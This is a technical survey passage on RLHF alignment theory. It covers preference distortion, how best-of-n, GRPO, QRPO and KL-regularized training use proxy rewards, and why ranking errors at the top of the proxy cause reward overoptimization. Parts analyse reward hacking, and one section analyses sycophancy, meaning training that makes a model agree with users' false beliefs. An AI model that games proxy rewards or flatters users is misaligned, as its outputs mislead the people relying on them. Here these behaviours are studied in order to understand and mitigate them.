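Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the case where all of these conditions hold for each person but people want different things. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. The true reward of a response is its average utility across people. Many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, but in this setting each person may supply only one comparison.

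Suppose β = 4.6, so that someone picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. About 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. The other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The first group almost always picks A, and the second picks B 61% of the time, so each response wins half of all comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is only 0.08. If A and B swapped utilities, B would be better and the win rates would still be even, so it is impossible to tell which response is better from any number of these comparisons.

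Pairwise comparisons obscure the size of strong preferences because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the reward gap grows. A gap of 10 is ten times as large as a gap of 1, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half.

Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that the method learns, in the worst case over all populations. Their lower bound extends the example to many responses, all like B except for a single one like A. Every win rate is one half, so a method can only guess, and it almost always misses the good response. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

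(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with infinitely many people.

| How often people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 |

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

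Distortion is a ratio, so it is meaningful only if utilities have a true zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would leave all choices the same but cut the ratio between A and B from 2.3 to 1.1. The averages also assume that one person's utilities are comparable with another's.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It skips the single reward and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. Let U(π) be the average utility of this policy and U(π*) that of the best one. Gölz and colleagues bound the Bradley–Terry curve by straight lines to show that

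(win rate of π against π*) − 1/2 ≤ β [U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π*)],

where ℓ = (1/β) × [1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2]. The left side is at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. At β = 4.6, Nash learning therefore gets at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. If there is no limit on how far the trained policy can move from the base policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound, so at most 5.5 at β = 4.6. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

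An example with β = 4.6 shows how optimizing under a KL limit can favor a response with lower average utility. Suppose 96% of people give responses A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.04. A beats B 69% of the time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.9% against 4.4%) because B's few supporters prefer it strongly. If C makes up 98% of the responses that annotators see, and A and B 1% each, most comparisons involving A or B are against C, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. Suppose the base policy gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. A KL limit of 0.69 nats lets the optimizer put nearly all the probability on either A or B but keeps C rare, so it puts nearly all of it on B.

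This failure requires comparison data that differ greatly from the base policy's responses. Nobody has shown that it can be as severe when the data match those responses. But Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can help if the method links that person's answers. Under certain conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, according to work that Halpern and colleagues survey. But a second comparison doesn't improve the worst case for RLHF or Nash learning, because both pool the comparisons without tracking who made them. Response times can also indicate how strongly someone prefers an answer.

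Knowing something about the user can help too. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives different groups different responses and achieves the same optimal bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

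One test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one error-free comparison per person. The theoretical bound on distortion is infinite when comparisons have no errors, but the distortion in this test was small. The average for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen uniformly at random, without any training. Nash learning raised average utility for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups.

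## What each optimization method takes from the proxy

Comparisons between responses reveal their order more reliably than the gaps between them. How much errors in those gaps matter depends on the optimizer. Some methods use only the proxy's ranking of a prompt's responses, so changing the scores without changing the ranking doesn't affect them, while other methods are affected by every change in a gap.

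### Changes to the proxy that leave the result the same

Best-of-n draws *n* responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Like any method that picks the highest score, it uses only the ranks of the rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes it as a reweighting of the base policy. If a fraction *u* of the base policy's responses score no higher than a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by about n × u^(n−1). With *n* = 10, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 9 times as likely, and the median response about one-fiftieth as likely. A quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%, of the base policy's responses, also uses only ranks.

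KL-regularized training, the standard form of RLHF, maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that described annotators.) Let r(y) be the proxy reward of response *y* to a given prompt. The ideal policy for that prompt is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as

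E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on the policy, and its divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π_β.

The sizes of score differences matter here because each extra point multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by exp(1/β). Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect, since Z cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the unit of the scores doesn't matter either if the developer fixes the KL divergence and adjusts β to match.

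*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which applies the same exponential weights to a sample of *n* responses. The method picks one response with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its proxy reward and a larger λ favors high scores more strongly. Its choice therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, while ordinary best-of-n uses only their order.

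Policy gradient methods train a model in small steps, raising the probability of responses that score above average. In one popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the trainer draws several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the scores' unit and zero point separately for each prompt but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. Training therefore discourages the middle response in the second group but neither encourages nor discourages it in the first. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a prompt whose scores barely differ as much influence as one whose scores differ widely.

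Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, remove the gaps as well. Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. It then trains the model toward the ideal KL-regularized policy for these quantiles. Without ties, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so the normalizing constant has a simple formula:

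Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, the ideal policy's responses fall on average at the 90th percentile of the base policy's responses, and the KL divergence between the two policies is 1.3 nats. Both figures hold for any proxy without ties. The result is close to best-of-*n* with *n* = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

| Method | Changes to the proxy that leave the result the same |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-n, quantilizers, QRPO | Any strictly increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
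| GRPO | r → ar + b with a > 0, and a different *a* and *b* for each prompt if desired |
| KL-regularized training with a fixed KL limit | r → ar + b with a > 0, with the same *a* for all prompts that share the limit |
| KL-regularized training with fixed β, soft best-of-n with fixed λ | r → r + b, and a different *b* for each prompt if desired |

### Why correct order within a prompt is enough for KL-regularized training

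Although KL-regularized training uses sizes, a proxy that gets only the order right can't make it overoptimize a prompt. Let t(y) be the true reward and let *s* = 1/β, so that a larger *s* means stronger optimization. Differentiating the logarithm of the ideal policy shows that ln π(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E[r] as *s* grows. Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and the others lose it. The expected true reward therefore changes at the rate

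dE[t]/ds = Σ π(y) t(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(t, r),

the covariance of the true reward and the proxy reward under the current policy. If Y and Y′ are two independent draws from that policy, the covariance is also

Cov(t, r) = ½ E[(t(Y) − t(Y′)) (r(Y) − r(Y′))].

When the proxy is an increasing function of the true reward, differences in proxy and true reward always have the same sign, so the covariance can't be negative. Increasing optimization pressure therefore never lowers the expected true reward. Ties in the proxy don't change this, because they only make some of the products zero.

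An optimizer free to choose any gamble can lose true reward even under a perfectly ordered proxy, as in the earlier example where it gave up a guaranteed 6 for an even gamble between 0 and 10. The KL-regularized solution can't make that trade. As *s* grows, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with the proxy reward. This shifts probability from responses below a cutoff score to those above it, so the new policy stochastically dominates the old one. If the base policy always gives the middle response, so does the solution at every *s*.

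Perfect order is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every base policy, because if the proxy ranks any two responses in the wrong order, a base policy might produce only those two.

The sizes of the proxy rewards determine how fast the true reward rises and how much KL divergence the rise costs. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the base policy gives each one a third of the time, and β = 1. If the proxy equals the true reward, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the ideal policy gives the responses 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Other proxies with the same order give different results:

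| Proxy rewards | Expected true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 1.01 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Any of these, replaced by quantiles | 1.22 | 0.04 |

Optimizing the third proxy yields a higher true reward than optimizing the true reward, but only because it moves the policy much further from the base policy. With β raised to about 6.3, so that both policies have a KL divergence of 0.27 nats, the proxy achieves a true reward of 1.55, slightly less than the 1.58 from optimizing the true reward. No proxy can do better than the true reward at equal KL divergence, because reweighting by the true reward maximizes expected true reward for a given divergence.

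When the proxy makes ranking errors, the covariance can change sign during optimization. In the earlier three-response example, where the proxy overrates a rare bad response, the covariance is positive under the base policy. It falls to zero at a β of about 0.035 and a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats, where the true reward peaks at 0.86. Beyond that point, probability shifts to the bad response mainly from the best one, and the true reward falls.

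Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as optimization strengthens or reverses direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, such as the average true reward reversing direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. If response quality rises, falls and rises again toward the top of that ranking, the expected true reward can reverse more than once.

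The covariance formula also applies to any behavior that can be scored. Shapira and colleagues use it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that KL-regularized training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Under weak optimization, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average proxy reward than correcting ones.

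Stronger optimization can reverse which type of answer becomes more common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. With β = 10, the averages of exp(r/β) are 1.11 for correcting and 1.02 for agreeing, so agreement becomes rarer. Lowering β to 1 strengthens the optimization and changes the averages to 2.7 and 221, so the few high-scoring answers make agreement much more common.

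With several prompts, ranking the responses to each prompt correctly is still enough in the ideal case. The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, so the true reward can't fall on any prompt, or on average. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it faces the trade-offs between prompts described earlier, and the sizes of the proxy's reward differences affect which prompts improve and which get worse.

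### Is order consistency enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only order consistency, which they define as ranking any two prompt–response pairs as the true reward does, even when the prompts differ. They reason that because developers use the reward model to find good responses, "it is sufficient to learn the reward function up to a monotonic transformation". On this view, the Bradley–Terry model is one way to learn an order. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison and use the classifier's log odds as the reward.

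For best-of-n, it is enough for the proxy to rank the responses to each prompt in the same order as the true reward. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest true reward, and drawing one more response can never lower that maximum. In ideal KL-regularized training, the same ordering guarantees that stronger optimization does not lower the expected true reward, but the amount of change at a given β depends on the sizes of the proxy's reward differences.

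Order alone doesn't guarantee even the direction for ordinary policy gradient training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes a simple model in which each response has its own adjustable logit, a number that determines its probability. Training raises each logit at a rate equal to

probability × (proxy reward − average proxy reward).

Common responses therefore move faster than rare ones, which the ideal solution doesn't allow for. The consequences can be harmful even without a ranking error. Take three responses with these values:

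| Response | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Rate of change of logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 1 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Best | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 |

The middle response's logit rises much faster than the best response's, so the best response loses probability. The expected true reward starts at 1.8 and falls at first, while the expected proxy reward rises. With the same proxy and base policy, the ideal KL-regularized solution would raise the expected true reward from the start, because the proxy and true rewards have a covariance of 2.4 under the base policy.

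Natural policy gradient removes the probability factor in this simple model, so it follows the ideal path. But it is impractical for a large language model because it would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

Order consistency is also hard to achieve from noisy labels. Sun and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators will usually agree with the true reward too. With one choice of constants, the model is guaranteed to rank at least 86% of pairs correctly if it matches the annotators on 99.95% of comparisons and the annotators are at least 99.5% reliable on 95% of pairs. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators agreed with one another far less often than such reliable annotators would. Even if the conditions held, the model could misrank up to 14% of pairs, and the covariance argument covers only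 proxies that make no ranking errors.

Sun and colleagues suggest improving the labels by having annotators compare responses to different prompts. Under their assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average, so annotators label them more accurately. For example, if annotators are right 67% of the time at the typical reward gap between two responses to one prompt, doubling the spread of rewards raises this to 78%. But some of the extra spread may come from differences between the prompts, and labeling those differences correctly doesn't help an optimizer choose between two responses to the same prompt.

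### Reward variance and the speed of training

A policy can also improve very slowly when trained on a proxy that ranks every response correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the proxy's scores are for the policy's likely responses. Variance is low if the proxy gives those responses nearly the same score, even if it ranks them correctly.

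The covariance formula gives a simple reason to expect slow progress. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, so if the proxy's standard deviation is close to zero, the true reward can rise only slowly as 1/β grows. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for actual policy gradient training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

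(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over training prompts under the initial policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this lower limit on training time tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy. In outline, low variance makes the gradient small, and it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

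A second theorem compares two reward models used to train the same initial policy. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. The second ranks almost every pair incorrectly, but training with it is fast because it scores one very good response much higher than all the others. Its mistakes all involve responses that become rare early in training.

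To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The gold reward came from ArmoRM, a larger reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by squeezing the gold reward's values together without changing their order. All six had the same overall scale. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11, while the other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses.

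The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the data), some imperfect proxies raised it more than training on the gold reward did. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models. One was designed to combine high accuracy with low variance, which partly explains the negative correlation with accuracy.

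Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect proxies, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised the proxy reward the most, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because that model was inaccurate.

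Multiplying all the scores by a constant to counter low variance works in the ideal solution, where it is equivalent to lowering β. But actual training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the overall pattern.

Variance doesn't fully determine speed either, because policy gradient can get stuck on a common but mediocre response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example with true rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training on the true reward concentrates on it and then almost stops, because a policy that nearly always gives one response has a tiny gradient. Lowering the mediocre response's proxy reward to −1 ties it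 with the bad responses but reverses no pair, and it lets training move directly to the best response. The time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The same problem appeared when the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions. One proxy gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with the half-point proxy, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing proxy. When the two were about equally easy, both proxies tended to work well. A proxy that works for one model may therefore fail for another that starts with different skills.

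### Reshaping the proxy on purpose

Since KL-regularized training responds to sizes, developers can change its result by reshaping the scores without changing their order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early and influential way of doing so. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they replace the Bradley–Terry reward with the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

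u = ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))].

This transformation barely changes the gaps between rewards far below the reference and shrinks the gaps between rewards far above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change is safer because a reward model's scores probably don't reliably distinguish two such responses.

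Transforming each proxy before adding them can also change the order of the totals, even though it doesn't change either proxy's own order. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. The sums of their original rewards are equal, so training favors neither. The sum of the transformed rewards favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum gave better results at every KL level tested.

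Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reshaped reward should also have an upper and a lower bound. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the probability of beating a reference response directly, without the logarithm, so that rewards stay between 0 and 1. They compared it with other approaches on Gemma2-2B, using a reward model with about 70% pairwise accuracy and PPO, a policy gradient method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before this training:

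| Reward used in training | Win rate after one epoch, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- |
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score minus mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Log probability, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Probability (PAR) | 70.8% |

The methods in the second and third rows only change the unit and zero point at any given moment, so neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Surprisingly, one still collapsed while the other did almost as well as PAR. Scale probably explains the difference. Squeezing all scores into a range of 1 makes them smaller than dividing by the standard deviation does, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger and gives the critic smaller numbers to predict.

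PAR's bound hardly limits the ideal policy, so it probably helps by steadying training. With the experiment's KL penalty of 0.005, a reward range of 1 still allows the ideal policy to multiply the relative probability of two responses by up to e^200. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic. They also report that PAR barely improved the win rate of the best model saved during training. Its main advantage was keeping the win rate high for longer, so the stopping point could be chosen less precisely.

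QRPO's results suggest that a method can discard the sizes of score differences without losing much. Matrenok and colleagues compared it with REBEL, which trains on the differences between scores, and with DPO, which uses only which of two responses scored higher. Each method had a budget of 225 trained models. On programming problems, the average share of tests passed rose from 20.9% before training to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO and 26.1% with REBEL. On a chat benchmark, the best Llama model trained on one dataset had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% with QRPO, 47.7% with DPO and 46.3% with REBEL. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using sizes, because REBEL and DPO also learn from pairs of responses, while QRPO learns from one response at a time.

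## Why mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most

Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of responses, and when *n* is large, nearly every response it returns comes from the top few percent of that ranking. A few errors there can therefore do more damage than many errors lower down.

### Where best-of-n finds its winners

A response's percentile *u* is the share of the base policy's responses that have a lower proxy reward. If there are no ties, best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of a response at percentile *u* by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1), because any of the *n* samples could be that response and the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower.

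The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true reward of responses at percentile *u* of the proxy reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is therefore the average of this curve with n × u^(n−1) as the weight:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues use the same set-up. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Whether or Where?* to work out when best-of-n can get worse as *n* grows. The formula also holds for an average over many prompts, with Q averaged over the same prompts.

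The winner comes from the top fraction δ of the ranking with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n:

| n | Winners from the top 10% | Winners from the top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 9 | 61% | 9% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% |

With 256 samples, the result depends almost entirely on the true quality of the responses the proxy ranks in its top 1%. Khalaf and colleagues compare the danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

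### A proxy that is 98% accurate and one that is 60% accurate

Suppose each response's true reward equals its percentile in the true ranking, so rewards range from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, with an average of 0.5. A response's true reward is then also its chance of ranking above a random response from the base policy.

Like the earlier proxy that put the worst of 100 responses first, the "bottom-on-top" proxy ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst 1% of responses above all the others. It misranks a pair only when exactly one of the two responses belongs to that 1%, so its pairwise accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 98%. Its calibration curve is u + 0.01 up to the 99th percentile and u − 0.99 after that. Putting this curve into the formula gives

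V(n) = n/(n + 1) + 0.99^n − 0.99.

The "top-only" proxy puts the best 10% of responses first, in the correct order, and orders the rest at random. It gets half of the pairs within the lower 90% wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.81/2, or 59.5%. Its calibration curve is flat at 0.45 up to the 90th percentile and equals *u* above it.

| n | Perfect ranking | Bottom-on-top (98% accurate) | Top-only (59.5% accurate) |
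| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The bottom-on-top proxy does better at first, and its true reward peaks at *n* = 9. The top-only proxy overtakes it at *n* = 13. From *n* = 69 on, best-of-n with the bottom-on-top proxy is worse than picking a response at random.

High pairwise accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for best-of-n to be safe. The top-only proxy's pairwise accuracy is only slightly better than chance, but its results are almost perfect at *n* = 64.

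An error at the top is harmful only if it puts bad responses there. Suppose a proxy ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order within the best 1%. As optimization increases, the true reward peaks at about 0.993 and then slowly declines toward 0.990. This is technically overoptimization, but the loss is tiny because the response the proxy ranks first is still better than 99% of the others.

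Reversals do more harm when the best responses differ widely in true reward. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built proxies that matched the true reward except in the top few percent, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When only the top 5% was reversed, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around *n* = 50. At that *n*, 92% of the responses that best-of-n selects come from the reversed 5%.

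### When pairwise accuracy is enough

Pairwise accuracy does give a guarantee when *n* is small. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that best-of-n returns any given response at most *n* times as often as the base policy does. If the proxy misranks a share ε of pairs drawn from the base policy, it therefore misranks at most a share nε of pairs that match best-of-n's choice against a random response. Judged by the proxy, best-of-n beats a random response with probability n/(n + 1), so its true win rate is at least

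n/(n + 1) − nε.

For the bottom-on-top proxy, ε is 0.0198. The bound guarantees a win rate above one half for every *n* from 2 to 23, but at *n* = 64 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To double the largest safe *n*, a developer would have to roughly halve the error rate.

Sriraman and Block also prove that this dependence on the error rate is close to unavoidable. For any method that only samples from the base policy and scores the samples, some pair of proxy and true rewards makes the loss nearly as large as their bound for well-tuned best-of-n.

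Their guarantee covers how often best-of-n beats a random response, which they consider a more natural goal than expected reward when people only compare responses. It doesn't limit the loss in expected reward. Suppose the worst 1% of responses are disasters, each with a true reward of −100, and nothing else changes. The bottom-on-top proxy's accuracy is still 98%, and best-of-2 still beats a random response more than half the time. But the second sample raises the chance of returning a disaster from 1% to 1.99%, which lowers the expected true reward from −0.50 to −1.33.

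### Why best-of-n declines only if the calibration curve does

Gui and colleagues derive a formula for the value of one more sample. A new response changes the result only if it ranks above the best response so far. It then adds whatever the calibration curve gains or loses between the two percentiles. A level *u* lies between them when all *n* earlier responses fall below *u* and the new one lands above it, which has probability u^n × (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q with these probabilities as weights gives

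V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

None of the weights are negative, so if the curve never falls, adding samples never lowers the true reward. The weights are largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding the tenth sample depends most on the slope near the 90th percentile, and the effect of adding the hundredth depends most on the slope near the 99th.

For the bottom-on-top proxy, the rising parts of the curve add 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) with each new sample, and the drop at the 99th percentile subtracts 0.01 × 0.99^n. At *n* = 8, the next sample adds 0.0111 and subtracts 0.0092. At *n* = 9, it subtracts slightly more than it adds, so the decline begins.

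More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that the graph of true reward against *n* never has more turning points than the calibration curve. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, each further sample shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part. Once an extra sample fails to help, no later sample can help, so a developer can stop there. The bottom-on-top curve turns twice because it rises again slightly within the top 1%. Its true reward also turns twice, falling to about 0.009 near *n* = 900 and then rising slowly toward 0.010.

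If the curve peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average curve over prompts may have several peaks, and stopping at the first one may be a mistake.

Turning points low in the ranking may never make the true reward fall as *n* grows. Suppose a proxy puts the best 21% of responses first, in the correct order, and exactly reverses the rest. Reversal is the worst possible arrangement of the rest, because it gives better responses smaller weights. The proxy orders only 38% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. But its calibration curve falls and then rises, so the true reward can fall only at the start. Best-of-2 has a slightly higher true reward (0.502) than the base policy, so best-of-n is safe for every *n*. If the proxy ranked only the best 20% correctly, best-of-2 would score 0.496, slightly worse than a random response.

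Whether a real proxy's curve bends down at the top depends on how its errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues tested real reward models and found that such failures were rare.

### Faults that stay hidden until n is large

A fault in the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until *n* is near 1/δ. Suppose two calibration curves agree everywhere below the top δ, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two curves can give different results only when the winner comes from the top δ, so Gui and colleagues obtain

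|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^n ≤ nδ.

If the fault affects the top 0.1%, it can change the expected true reward by at most 0.01 at *n* = 10, 0.10 at *n* = 100, and 0.63 at *n* = 1,000. It changes pairwise accuracy by at most about 2δ, or 0.2 percentage points, which most tests would miss.

So no test up to a fixed *n* can rule out a later decline. Suppose a developer measures the true reward at every *n* up to 256 and finds it within 0.01 of the result for a perfect ranking. The proxy could still rank the worst possible responses in its top 0.004%, and best-of-n would start returning them regularly once *n* reached about 25,000. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest *n* tested.

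A similar limit applies to pass/fail checks, such as a test suite for programs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a system that makes *n* attempts and submits one of the passing attempts at random. If the check wrongly passes a share *f* of bad attempts, the success rate is at most *nf* lower than it would be with no false passes.

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the check passes all of them along with 1% of the incorrect ones. With 10 attempts, the success rate is 9.2%, close to the 9.6% for a perfect check. With 1,000 attempts, a perfect check would bring the success rate close to 100%, but this one brings it to only about 50%, because about half of the attempts that pass are incorrect. The success rate levels off instead of falling because no score leads the system to favor the incorrect attempts.

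### The same pattern in KL-regularized training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a similar result for the ideal solution of KL-regularized training. They make two assumptions:

- The true rewards of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The proxy reward is a function of the true reward and has the same even spread, so the proxy only rearranges the responses.

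Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on the penalty strength β, as it does with QRPO's quantiles. The expected true reward is

∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where Q(u) is the true reward of the response at percentile *u* of the proxy reward. This is again an average of the calibration curve with more weight toward the top. At β = 0.1, the highest percentile counts about 22,000 times as much as the lowest.

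The formula doesn't require the proxy to be a function of the true reward. If responses of equal quality get different proxy scores, it still holds with Q as an average. The assumption that proxy scores are evenly spread matters more. If the proxy gives a few responses extremely high scores, training concentrates on them sooner than the formula predicts.

The formula gives these expected true rewards for four proxies:

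| Proxy | Pairwise accuracy | KL 0.15 nats | KL 0.65 nats | KL 1.3 nats | KL 3.2 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best 40% correct, rest reversed | 64% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Best 10% correct, rest reversed | 19% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Bottom-on-top | 98% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues plot curves of this kind and conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that ranking those responses accurately is sufficient to guide training. They find that a proxy that is accurate for only the top 10% of responses quickly approaches the best achievable results at moderate KL divergence, and that accuracy on the top 40% is enough for nearly optimal results even in the worst case.

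Ranking the best responses correctly is sufficient only if optimization goes far enough. If the proxy ranks the best 10% of responses correctly and reverses the order of the rest, light optimization lowers the true reward, because most of the responses that gain probability come from the reversed part. The true reward doesn't return to the base policy's 0.5 until the KL divergence reaches about 0.7 nats. If the proxy ranks the best 40% correctly, the true reward never drops below 0.5.

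Their evidence for the other conclusion comes from proxies that reverse the order within the top part of the ranking. The true reward rises at first and then falls as the KL divergence grows. But if the proxy reverses the top fraction *c*, the true reward ends up at 1 − *c*, so a severe collapse requires reversing a large part of the ranking. A small error is disastrous only when it puts bad responses at the top, as in the bottom-on-top proxy.

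### Making the top of the ranking more accurate

Zhang and colleagues then tried to build rewards that are more accurate at the top. This is hard because a base model rarely produces excellent responses to learn from. Stronger models produce many, but a reward model trained on those responses may learn their style instead of what makes them good.

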